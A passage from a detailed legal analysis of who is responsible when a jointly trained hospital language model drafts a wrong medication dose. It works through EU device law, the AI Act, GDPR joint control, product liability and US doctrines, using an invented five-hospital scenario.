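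After release, the manufacturer has to monitor the device and report serious incidents. If the wrong dose at hospital B gave the coordinator reason to believe that the program did not comply, the coordinator would immediately have to correct, withdraw or recall the program at the other hospitals as well as at B.

If the national authority has reason to believe that a device caused damage, the regulation also requires it to help the injured patient get the manufacturer's documentation on request, within limits that protect personal data and intellectual property. The manufacturer must have enough financial cover for its potential liability, although product liability law has its own definition of manufacturer.

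### The exemption for a hospital's own devices

A hospital that makes a device for its own patients can avoid most of these duties. Article 5(5) exempts devices that health institutions in the EU make and use in-house from everything except the regulation's safety and performance requirements. The hospital has to meet several conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
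- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It explains in its documentation why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs well enough.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and confirms that it meets the safety requirements, or justifies any gaps.
- It documents the design, manufacture and performance of the device, and gives the authority information on request.
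- It reviews clinical experience and corrects faults.

The exemption does not cover manufacture on an "industrial scale", a term the regulation does not define. Member states may also restrict particular types of in-house device.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national representatives, interprets these conditions in its non-binding *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023). Under the guidance, a hospital must make and use the device within the same institution. A device used outside that legal entity at any point in its life cannot count as in-house.

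The five hospitals are separate legal entities, so their joint model fails this test in two ways. The four other hospitals and the coordinator helped to make the model that hospital B uses, and the coordinator transferred it to all five hospitals. Giving the coordinator's job to hospital A would not help, because A would still have to transfer the model to B.

The answer could be different if the five hospitals were sites of a single hospital group. MDCG accepts that several hospitals can belong to one legal entity, and lists a shared organisational number, quality management system and healthcare strategy as signs that they do, though national authorities may define a legal entity differently. A group that qualified could train the same model on the same 100,000 records and use it for the same patients without involving a notified body.

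This distinction makes some sense because a single group can examine and correct the records at every site and stop the program everywhere, and one management answers to the authority for both making and using it. Hospital B can do none of this at E. But the benefit depends more on legal form than on risk, since a large group could expose far more patients to a wrong dose than five small hospitals.

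### Ways around the transfer ban

Hospital A could try to keep the program on its own computers and send finished drafts to the others. MDCG allows remote use within one legal entity and allows institutions to share the results of an in-house device. It does not allow an institution to make the device itself available to another legal entity, so B's staff could not log in and use it. Under Article 6 of the regulation, a device used commercially to provide diagnosis or treatment at a distance must also comply fully, even if the service is free. A regular drafting service for four other hospitals would be hard to keep outside that rule.

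It would be safer for hospital A to share its training instructions than its program, because MDCG does not regard a written protocol for making a device as a device. Each hospital could then build its own program from its own records, but that program would not learn from the other hospitals' patients.

Third, the coordinator could release the joint model for research only. Device rules do not cover products used purely for research, and several of the networks described earlier present their work as research. MDCG also lets a hospital use a research product as a component of an in-house device. B could then build its own drafting program around the joint model and become that program's manufacturer.

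This is the most promising route for the five hospitals, but labelling the model as research would look artificial because they had tuned it specifically to write medication instructions. B would also have to document how it made the device. MDCG expects this to include the raw materials and the control of suppliers, so B would need to know a good deal about the training records of the other four hospitals. B could not use the exemption if it had built the program purely to save money, without a clinical reason. It also could not offer the program as an app for patients to use at home, although it could give them the finished instructions.

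### From device status to high-risk AI

*MDCG 2025-6*, joint guidance from the MDCG and the Artificial Intelligence Board (MDCG, 2025), explains when medical AI is high-risk under the AI Act. The system must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law must require a notified body to assess it. Software in class IIa or above meets the second condition, but most class I devices and all in-house devices do not.

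| Arrangement | Device manufacturer | In-house exemption | High-risk under the AI Act because it is a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator supplies the program to five separate hospitals | Coordinator | No | Yes, in class IIa or above |
| Hospital A coordinates and supplies the other four | Hospital A | No | Yes, in class IIa or above |
| Five sites of one legal entity make and use the program | The hospital group | Possible | No, if exempt |
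| B builds its own program around a research model | Hospital B | Arguable | No, if exempt |

A hospital group with an exempt program would therefore not have to follow the AI Act's rules on training data and human oversight for high-risk systems, or keep the logs that could show whether the program had received a patient's kidney test. Device law would still require the group to manage risks and document the program's performance.

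This reading follows the wording of the AI Act, but the result is less convincing for a language model than for a typical in-house product. One of MDCG's examples is a mixture of chemicals that a laboratory prepares for its own genetic tests. Staff can control its ingredients much more easily than the behaviour of a model with 8 billion parameters. MDCG refers to the "inherent possible risks" of in-house medical AI and promises further guidance on suitable requirements.

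An in-house program could still be high-risk if the hospital group used it for emergency triage, because Annex III of the AI Act lists that use whether or not a notified body is involved. In that case, the device exemption would probably not avoid the high-risk rules, although the joint guidance does not settle the question.

Devices that are not exempt may still get a grace period. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system qualifies if the first unit of its type lawfully reaches the market before the high-risk duties begin in August 2028, and later copies are covered until the design changes significantly. This would give the coordinator a reason to release the program early and then avoid major changes, even if new training data would make it safer.

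### The proposed revision of the device rules

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would make joint projects easier. *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, a summary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, reports that a hospital could transfer an in-house device to a legally independent institution if this served public health. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* adds that hospitals would no longer have to show that the market offers no equivalent device.

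Hospital A might then be able to share the program with the other four. For diagnostic devices, the proposed text reproduced by LabMed, a British association for laboratory medicine, would require both institutions to keep the device traceable and the recipient to report incidents to the institution that supplied it. If the same rules applied to the drafting program, B would have to tell A about the wrong dose, which would help A warn the others. But discharge instructions may not be important enough to public health to justify the transfer, and a model that five hospitals made together may not count as A's in-house device.

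The Commission also wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act. Parliament and the member states rejected this in the AI Act amendments of July 2026, which keep devices under the high-risk rules. As a compromise, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that particular AI Act duties can be limited. The subject may come up again, because in June 2026 several member states still favoured limiting the Act's application to devices, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

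A less prominent change could have a similar effect. Gleiss Lutz reports that the proposal would put medical software in class I by default, with higher classes for listed situations. Software that moved down to class I would normally no longer need a notified body, so it would no longer count as high-risk simply for being a device. The firm doubts that much software would move, because the exceptions are broad. The drafting program should stay in a higher class anyway because of the risk of a fatal overdose.

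None of this is law yet. In June the member states were still working towards a common position, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote in December. Until a revision takes effect, the five hospitals have to plan on the basis that the transfer ban applies.

### Manufacturers in the United States

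The name on the program would matter less if the five hospitals were in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) quality rules define a manufacturer as anyone who "designs, manufactures, fabricates, assembles, or processes a finished device", including someone who only develops its specifications. Several parties can therefore be manufacturers of one device. The coordinator would clearly qualify. Hospital E could argue that its update is only a component, since the rules generally do not apply to component makers. That argument would be harder to make if E had also helped write the program's specifications.

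US law has no close equivalent of Article 5(5) for hospitals. It exempts licensed practitioners from registering with the FDA if they make or alter devices solely for their own practice. In an example from the FDA's policy on medical software, a doctor who creates an app for recording heart signals can share it with colleagues in the same group practice, but becomes a manufacturer by promoting it to doctors in general.

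It is less clear whether a hospital can rely on an exemption written for practitioners. In 2000 the FDA decided to treat hospitals that reprocess single-use devices as manufacturers. In 2025, however, a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule on tests laboratories develop for their own use, because the court considered the tests professional services, not devices. Hospital B could try a similar argument for software its staff built for its own patients, but a coordinator that supplies five hospitals would have a much weaker case.

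Some software is not a device at all under US law. Since 2016 the law has excluded decision support that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's notes.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

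The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A program whose draft gives a single dose could qualify, but only if the clinician can see how it arrived at the dose, so it might have to show the kidney test and the dosing guideline it relied on. A program that sent instructions straight to patients would fall outside the exclusion from the device rules, which covers only support for professionals.

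### Approving future retraining in advance

If the program is a device, the coordinator will want to retrain it without applying to the FDA each time. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release, without a new application, versions that follow the plan. FDA guidance covers both updates that are the same at every site and updates adapted to particular sites.

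The coordinator's plan could allow retraining on new records from the same five hospitals if each version passed a test on 100 kidney patients per hospital. To pass, the program might have to state the right dose in at least 98 per cent of all cases and at least 95 per cent at each hospital. A new version that got 100 right at A, 93 at B, 100 at C, 99 at D and 100 at E would be right in 492 of 500 cases, or 98.4 per cent, but would fail because of its result at B. With only the overall threshold, the coordinator could release it.

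The plan would cover only the changes it describes. The coordinator might need to submit a new application to add a sixth hospital's records if the plan had not provided for it. If hospital C retrained its own copy outside the plan, C might become a manufacturer too, because the FDA's definition includes anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications. The practitioner exemption might protect C's clinicians, but it is again unclear whether it extends to the hospital.

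In the EU, the AI Act makes an exception for planned changes, and MDCG extends it to device law, so a change covered by the initial assessment does not count as a change to the certified device. But MDCG describes this option for systems that continue to learn after release, and the joint model changes only when the coordinator issues a new version, so it is unclear whether the exception applies. Solicitors Journal reports that the December 2025 proposal would allow manufacturers to agree plans for changes with notified bodies under device law itself, which could remove some of this doubt.

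## Shared responsibility in data protection law

Unlike the AI Act, European data protection law defines a legal role for organisations that act jointly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that decide together how to use personal data share responsibility for that use. The Court of Justice of the EU has ruled in several cases on what counts as deciding together.

Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and processing means almost anything one can do with it, including storing and deleting it. A controller "determines the purposes and means" of processing, which are why and how it happens. Two or more controllers that determine these together are joint controllers. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a cloud company does when it stores a hospital's files. These roles depend on what each party does, so a coordinator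 does not become a processor just because a contract calls it one.

### The arrangement and the claim for damages

Article 26 of the GDPR requires joint controllers to agree on who does what to comply with the regulation, especially who informs people about the use of their data and who handles their requests. The arrangement must reflect the parties' real roles, and they must make the essence of it available to the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, recommends a binding contract. But people can exercise their GDPR rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever the arrangement says, and the authorities do not have to follow it.

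Article 82 of the GDPR takes the same approach to compensation. Under paragraph 4, each controller or processor involved in the same processing and responsible for damage it causes is liable for all of that damage. Under paragraph 5, one that has paid in full can claim back from the others the part that corresponds to their responsibility. A controller escapes liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

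Suppose the joint model, while drafting instructions for someone else, reproduces the name and diagnosis of one of hospital E's patients. E had promised to remove names from its records but missed some, and the coordinator had skipped an agreed test for such leaks. The patient suffers a loss of €20,000 and can claim all of it from the coordinator. If a court finds E 70 per cent responsible and the coordinator 30 per cent, the coordinator can recover €14,000 from E. If E cannot pay, the coordinator bears that loss, not the patient. The paragraph contains no formula for the shares, but they depend on responsibility for the damage, so E could not limit its share to 5 per cent by citing how few records it supplied.

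Recital 146 of the GDPR, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the purpose as "full and effective compensation". It also lets a court with all the parties before it divide the payment among them immediately, as long as the patient still receives the full amount.

### Control without access to the data

The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted joint control broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie*, a German education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook stored cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. A regulator ordered the company to deactivate the page because nobody had told visitors about this. The company replied that the regulator should have pursued Facebook. According to *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), the Court's press release on the judgment, the company was a joint controller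 because it could set criteria for the statistics, such as the age and interests of its target audience, and so request the processing that produced them. It made no difference that Facebook's terms were non-negotiable. Hospital E might likewise have had to accept the coordinator's terms or stay out, but that would not stop it from being a joint controller.

The case *Jehovan todistajat* is closer to the position of a coordinator that organises training on records it never sees. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes on the people they visited, including their religious beliefs and family circumstances. The religious community organised the preaching and drew maps to divide up the areas. *A religious community, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses, is a controller* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018) reports that the community and its preachers were joint controllers, even if the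 community had no access to the notes and had given no written instructions about them.

In the third case, Lithuania's public health centre chose a company in 2020 to build an app for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. The centre's staff helped write the app's questions, but the centre never signed a contract or bought the app. In less than two months, 3,802 people entered data such as their names, addresses and identification numbers. The data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. The centre argued that the company was the only controller, while the company argued that it was only a processor and the centre was the controller.

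The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) left the final decision to the Lithuanian court but considered that the centre had, in principle, helped to determine the purposes and means, because it had commissioned the app for its own task and shaped the questions. The centre could be a controller without processing any data itself, unless it had expressly objected before the app became public. The Court added that parties can be joint controllers without a common decision if their separate decisions complement each other and each has a tangible effect on why and how the processing happens. Article 26 obliges joint controllers to make an arrangement between them, but they are joint controllers even if they have not made one.

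Joint controllers can have different levels of responsibility. The Court said that they may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, and that each one's level of responsibility depends on the circumstances. The law firm Kingsley Napley sees a tension with Article 26(3), which lets individuals exercise their rights against any of the controllers, regardless of its level of responsibility. The ruling and the article are compatible if unequal responsibility affects only fines and the division of losses among the controllers. A patient of hospital E could then demand information from hospital A, even though A had much less to do with the patient's file.

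### Control over some stages only

Joint control may also cover only some of the operations performed on the data. Fashion ID, a German clothing retailer, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they did not click it or have a Facebook account. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The operator of a website that features a Facebook 'Like' button* (2019), the retailer could be a joint controller of the collection and transmission of the data, from which it gained publicity. It was not a controller of what Facebook alone did with the data afterwards. It therefore had to inform visitors about the collection and transmission, and needed consent only for those operations.

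The Court applied the same limit to IAB Europe, an online advertising trade association that wrote rules for recording, in a string of characters, which uses of their data people had agreed to. SCL's *CJEU issues ruling in IAB Europe referral about auctioning of personal data* reports that the Belgian regulator fined the association, which appealed. *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) held that the association could be a joint controller with its members even without direct access to the data, but was not automatically a joint controller for later processing by others for targeted advertising. Freshfields' *IAB Europe judgment C-604/22* explains that the association did not appear to be involved after the string had recorded people's preferences, though the national courts still had to confirm this.

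### The five hospitals as joint controllers

Applied to the invented case, these rulings suggest that the controllers change from stage to stage.

| Stage | Who helps to decide why and how | Likely controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records for treatment | Each hospital, for its own patients | That hospital |
| Local training | The hospitals agree on the purpose; the coordinator supplies the code and settings | The five hospitals and the coordinator, jointly |
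| Combining the updates | The coordinator, by rules the hospitals accepted | The same six, if the updates are personal data |
| Releasing the joint model | The coordinator | The coordinator, if the model contains personal data; also the hospitals, if they decide on releases together |
| Drafting instructions for B's patient | Hospital B | Hospital B |

The supplier of the base model is not included because it had no say in how the hospitals used their records. Hospital A could object that it had no influence over what Hospital E did with its own files. That objection would be more convincing if each hospital had joined separately on the coordinator's terms than if the five had planned the project together.

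Medical projects have accepted this reading. Malpetti and colleagues describe a European pilot study in which all the participating institutions were jointly responsible for the purpose and means of processing, and signed agreements similar to those for a multi-hospital clinical trial. In another consortium, the data owners made a joint controller agreement to support a server they treated as a trusted environment.

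A hospital that came to distrust the joint model could use the exception in the Lithuanian case by expressly objecting before the release. This would probably free it from responsibility for any personal data in the released model, but not for the training it had already taken part in.

The GDPR is much less useful to B's patient, who received the wrong dose. Article 82 covers damage from an infringement of the GDPR, and a bad draft is not necessarily an infringement. B might have breached the rule that personal data must be accurate if it had given the program another patient's kidney test. Even then, the other hospitals would not be joint controllers of that stage, because they had no part in deciding how B used its patient's notes. To recover the €1 million, the patient would normally have to rely on personal injury law.

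### Whether updates and models are personal data

Hospital records are personal data, so the GDPR applies to local training. It is less clear whether the GDPR still applies when a hospital shares only model updates. In *Federated Learning: a Tangible Solution for GDPR Compliance?*, Bürgler argues that both the updates and the joint model may be personal data if someone could use them to identify a patient.

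Whether data count as personal may depend on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes before passing comments to the consultancy Deloitte. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that only the board could link the codes to names. In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that such coded data are not personal data for everyone in every case. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, their status depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition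 of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR uses identical definitions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR.

On this approach, an update masked by secure aggregation is probably not personal data for the coordinator, but an unmasked one might be, because of the reconstruction attacks described earlier. The pilot study that Malpetti and colleagues describe was more cautious, treating its exchanges as coded rather than anonymous data even though it protected them with cryptography. Malpetti and colleagues note that many known attacks work only under unrealistic assumptions, but say institutions may still want mathematical proof before they treat updates as anonymous.

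Even with masking, the coordinator would still have duties as a joint controller of the local training, because joint control does not require access to the data. If the update is personal data for E, which holds the patient files, E may also have to tell its patients about the coordinator, even if the coordinator could never identify them. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the duty to tell people about the recipients of their data depends on the controller's viewpoint when it collects the data.

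For finished models, the main guidance is the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024. It rejects the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must meet two conditions, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

1. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
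2. The likelihood of obtaining such data by putting questions to the model, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

One way to test the second condition is to give the joint model the first half of an old discharge letter and check whether it completes the letter with the real patient's details. The coordinator has no letters, so each hospital would have to run the test itself. If hospital E refused, the coordinator would have little evidence that the model was anonymous with regard to E's patients.

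A model that fails either condition contains personal data, and every hospital that stores a copy is processing data about the other hospitals' patients. One of E's patients could then ask for their data to be erased. Bürgler explains that federated learning makes erasure harder because the usual methods need the training data or a detailed history of the training. Methods designed for federated learning remove a whole institution's contribution, which would be drastic for one patient's request. A coordinator that stored the updates to trace errors would have some of the history it needed, but it would also hold more data that might count as personal.

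If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers the model itself, though it still covers the notes that B feeds into it. This holds under the opinion even if one hospital trained on its records unlawfully. If the model is not anonymous, B should have made appropriate checks on whether the model's developers used personal data lawfully.

Some projects try to avoid these questions by anonymising the records before training. EUCAIM, a European federation for cancer images, lets hospitals keep their data on site but normally expects it to be anonymised. In *EUCAIM's Legal Handbook for Data Protection Officers and Legal teams*, Martínez Martínez (2025) explains that the consortium must approve, case by case, any sharing of data that is only coded. Anonymisation would be difficult for the five hospitals, because discharge notes are free text and can identify a patient in many ways besides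 the name.

### Copying joint control into AI law

Lawmakers could add a similar role to the AI Act. Parties that together decided a model's purpose and how to train it would be joint providers, and would have to divide the work in a written arrangement. The coordinator could not avoid responsibility by saying that it had never seen E's records, and E could not avoid it by saying that it had not released the model. The authority could send an order to any member of the consortium, even if the consortium had no legal personality. The arrangement would also have to name the party that would test the model on kidney patients.

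In *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, Guild (2024) interprets the Lithuanian judgment as the Grand Chamber's first on legal responsibility for the use of personal data by AI tools, although the judgment never mentions AI. The judgment shows that the Court will hold an organisation responsible for software it helped to shape but did not build. But the dispute was about the data that an app collected, not about whether the app had given bad advice.

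That difference matters because joint control divides processing into stages. In *Fashion ID*, the Court could separate the transmission of data from what Facebook did next, and a breach at one stage could be unrelated to the other. A model's behaviour results from all the stages together. The wrong dose may depend on E's records, the coordinator's weights and B's instructions to the model, and it appears only when B uses the program. If joint providers were responsible only for the stages they had helped to decide, E could say that the harm arose in B's clinic, and B could say that it arose in training. The patient would then need evidence of what caused the harm, which federated training tends not to leave. The leaked diagnosis was easier to trace because it contained a name that led back to E.

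Dividing responsibility by stage is less of a problem when the fault is an omission. In the earlier case of two updates that were harmless on their own, nobody can assign the overdose to one stage, but testing the combined model is part of the release stage. Under a rule copied from data protection law, whoever decided on the release would be responsible for failing to test the model. If the coordinator had run a reasonable test that missed the problem, nobody would be at fault under that rule.

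Lawmakers could instead treat everything from data selection to release as a single stage, and make each joint provider liable for all the harm unless it proved it was not in any way responsible. This would suit how models work, but it would be hard on E. With secure aggregation and no stored updates, E might be unable to prove that its records were harmless, and might have to pay the full €1 million before trying to recover anything from the others. E would at least have a strong reason to insist on better evidence before joining.

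A more modest change would copy Article 26 but not Article 82. The parties would have to record who checks the data, who tests the joint model and who can stop its release, and an authority could penalise them if they did not. This would not decide who compensates B's patient, but E would have a duty to check its dosing records whether or not the coordinator asked it to.

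## Who pays an injured person

Data protection law gives hospital B's patient little help in recovering the €1 million, so the patient has to rely on negligence or product liability. A negligence claim, which requires proof that somebody was careless, would usually begin with hospital B. In a product liability claim, which would usually begin with the coordinator, the patient only has to prove that a defect in the drafting program caused the injury, however careful its makers were.

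### Negligence at hospital B

The patient could sue both B and the clinician who approved the draft. The details differ between countries, but the patient generally has to prove four things:

1. The defendant owed the patient a duty of care.
2. The defendant did less than a reasonably competent clinician or hospital would have done.
3. This failure caused the injury.
4. The injury led to a loss.

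B and its clinician clearly owed a duty to the patient they were treating, and medical bills and lost income would prove much of the loss. To prove carelessness, the patient could show that a recent kidney test was in the file and that the clinician approved the draft without checking the file. The patient must also show that checking would have helped. If the dose was twice the maximum for that level of kidney function, a competent clinician would have noticed. But if the laboratory had not yet returned the result, checking the file might have changed nothing.

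In most legal systems a hospital must pay for its employees' negligence. B may also have been careless itself, for instance by never trying the program on kidney patients or by expecting one clinician to approve 60 drafts an hour. The patient can prove all this from B's files and staff, without learning what was in hospital E's records, so B is often the easiest party to sue, even if others were more at fault.

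The claim fails if B tested the program properly and a competent clinician could have missed the error. The patient then has to claim against the parties that made the model. E never treated the patient, so a court would first have to accept that a hospital owes a duty to other hospitals' patients when it prepares training records. The case for such a duty is good, because E knew what the records were for. But the patient would still need evidence that E's records led to the wrong dose, and joint training may not have left any.

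A World Health Organization (WHO) policy brief of 10 November 2026 raises the same problem. According to the abstract in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026), AI's complexity can make it hard for patients to establish fault and causation, and uncertainty over how manufacturers, professionals and organisations share responsibility may make this harder. In November 2025, WHO reported that only 8 per cent of countries in its European region had liability standards for AI in health.

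### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, means an injured person does not need to prove carelessness. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. If the coordinator released the drafting program on 5 December 2026, the patient might first have to persuade a court that software is a product.

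The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on the hospital's own computers or in the cloud. Its recitals add that AI system providers should count as manufacturers, but that information is not a product.

The coordinator might therefore argue that a wrong dose is only wrong information. In the *Krone* case of 2021, the EU Court of Justice held that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Its column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The argument is weaker for the drafting program. The recitals exclude the content of files such as e-books but expressly cover damage that software causes when it runs. Unlike the newspaper, the program worked out the dose from the patient's notes.

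Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The patient's €1 million could include medical costs, lost income and, where national law allows it, compensation for pain and suffering.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

A manufacturer is any natural or legal person who develops or produces a product, has someone else make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on it. The coordinator easily meets this definition. Unlike device law, the directive does not require a developer to market the product under its own name, so arguably all five hospitals are manufacturers of the joint model. But a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and only the coordinator released the program.

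The directive's definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital group that builds the program for its own patients can avoid much of device law through the in-house exemption, but it would still be a manufacturer. Public funding does not change this, because the recitals treat products made for a publicly funded service as commercial.

If B only uses the coordinator's program, it is not a manufacturer, and the patient needs a negligence claim to recover anything from B.

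Hospital C could become a manufacturer by retuning its copy if this substantially modifies the program outside the coordinator's control and C then puts it into service. Where product safety rules set a threshold for substantial modification, the directive uses it. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. If C's retuning removed the reminder to check kidney function, C could have to pay for the resulting overdoses even if it had been careful.

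C would escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This is simple for a car with new tyres and faulty airbags, but harder for a model, because retuning can change its answers to almost any question. C's best evidence would come from running the coordinator's original version on the same patient's notes. If that version gave the same wrong dose, the retuning probably did not cause the error. The coordinator stays liable for modifications it authorised, so it has another reason to be careful about allowing local retuning.

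### Whether an update is a component

The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. A component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible", including a raw material, that the manufacturer integrates into the product. E's update seems to fit this definition. One objection to treating E as a supplier under the AI Act was that nobody can pick out its update after averaging. That objection is weaker here, because a raw material such as flour can also make a product defective even though nobody can separate it out again.

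E could reply that an update is only information because it is a list of numbers derived from records. It could also argue that it never supplied the update commercially, since it sent it to a single non-profit partner for joint training. A court might accept either argument. Without a ruling, the status of updates remains open, although the definition's wide wording favours the patient.

Even if the update is a component, the patient has to show that it was defective and made the program defective. E also has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. Hospitals C and D could both use this defence in the earlier case of two harmless updates, because neither update was dangerous alone and the coordinator designed the way they were combined.

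The supplier of the base model may be a component maker too. If the base model already contained the wrong dose before the hospitals trained it, the patient could claim from the supplier as well as the coordinator, unless the exclusion for free software applies.

### Free software and non-profit coordinators

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the recitals, software counts as free and open-source only if its source code is open and anyone is free to use, change and redistribute the software. An open-weight base model does not necessarily qualify, because its licence may forbid some uses or its maker may keep the code secret.

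In principle, a non-profit organisation that supplies open-source software is not acting commercially. But being a non-profit does not by itself exempt the coordinator, and neither does charging nothing. Its position depends on how it supplies the program:

| How the coordinator supplies the program | Does the directive probably apply to it? |
|---|---|
| It publishes the program openly for anyone to use and change, and earns nothing from it | No |
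| It gives the program only to the five hospitals, which pay for it through membership fees | Yes |
| It gives the program only to the five hospitals, and a public grant pays for the work | Probably, because the program is not open and serves publicly funded care |
| It publishes the program openly but sells the hospitals a supported version | Yes, for the version it sells |

If the coordinator falls outside the directive, another party may be liable instead. A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, while the volunteers who wrote it are not. So if B builds its own drafting program around an openly published joint model, B could be liable for a fault in E's records that it could not see. If B uses the open program unchanged, the patient may have no product liability claim against anyone and would have to prove negligence.

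### What the patient has to prove

The patient has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals in the European Union text say that a warning cannot make a defective product safe, so a notice telling staff to check every dose would not be enough. They also say that manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration, such as a busy clinician approving a fluent draft.

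Only the fault of the patient, or of someone for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce the coordinator's liability, so it stays the same even if the clinician should have caught the mistake.

Patients rarely have the evidence they need, so once a patient has made the claim plausible, the directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The coordinator might have to hand over its test results and explain them in a form the court can understand, but it cannot hand over updates it never saw. The rule applies only to defendants, so if the patient has not sued E, only national law can oblige E to disclose its evidence.

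The court must also presume a defect in any of three situations, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that protects against the kind of damage that occurred. A coordinator that released the program without the assessment device law requires could be in this position.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

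If the patient's expert ran the program on the notes of 200 people with kidney disease and it stated too high a dose for 30 of them, that would be strong evidence of a defect. An overdose is typical of such a defect, so the court would presume that the defect caused the injury. The coordinator could still rebut that presumption, for instance with logs showing that B's software had left out the kidney test.

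If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and add that the patient does not have to explain how the AI system works.

This largely removes the tracing problem from the patient's claim against the coordinator, because the patient has to show that the program was defective but not whose records made it so. The coordinator faces that problem when it has paid the patient and tries to recover money from E. National law governs that claim, and the directive's presumptions are meant for people seeking compensation for an injury, so the coordinator may have to prove E's part in full, with whatever evidence it chose to keep.

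A claim against E itself is harder for the patient too. The court can presume that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But the text does not mention a presumption that a defective component made the product defective, and it may be impossible to prove that E's update did so.

The coordinator is also not liable if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. It probably could not use this defence just because it was unable to open E's records, since a test on kidney patients could have revealed the wrong doses without those records.

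### Where the directive is already national law

The member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had shown no public progress.

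The German parliament passed its law in the week of 9 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria had finished consulting on a draft by 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

A patient in a country that is late in implementing a directive usually cannot enforce it directly against a private company, but may be able to enforce it against a public body, as the Court of Justice held in 1986 in *Marshall*, a case about an English health authority. The patient might therefore be better placed if the coordinator was a public hospital rather than a private non-profit.

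The national laws will also differ somewhat, although the directive is meant to set the same level of protection everywhere. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Swedish and Finnish drafts omit the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which would make the presumption easier to obtain. Finland will also not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, which the directive permits. A patient given a wrong dose could therefore be compensated in Helsinki but not in Berlin.

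### Several possible wrongdoers in the United States

In the United States, liability for injuries is mostly a matter of state law, and courts have developed several doctrines for cases with more than one possible wrongdoer. Each doctrine arose from cases with much simpler facts than five hospitals training a model together.

Alternative liability comes from *Summers v. Tice*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1948. Two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet struck him in the eye. The injured man could not prove whose gun it came from. The court held each hunter liable unless he could show that the pellet had not come from his gun, because otherwise both would escape liability despite their carelessness.

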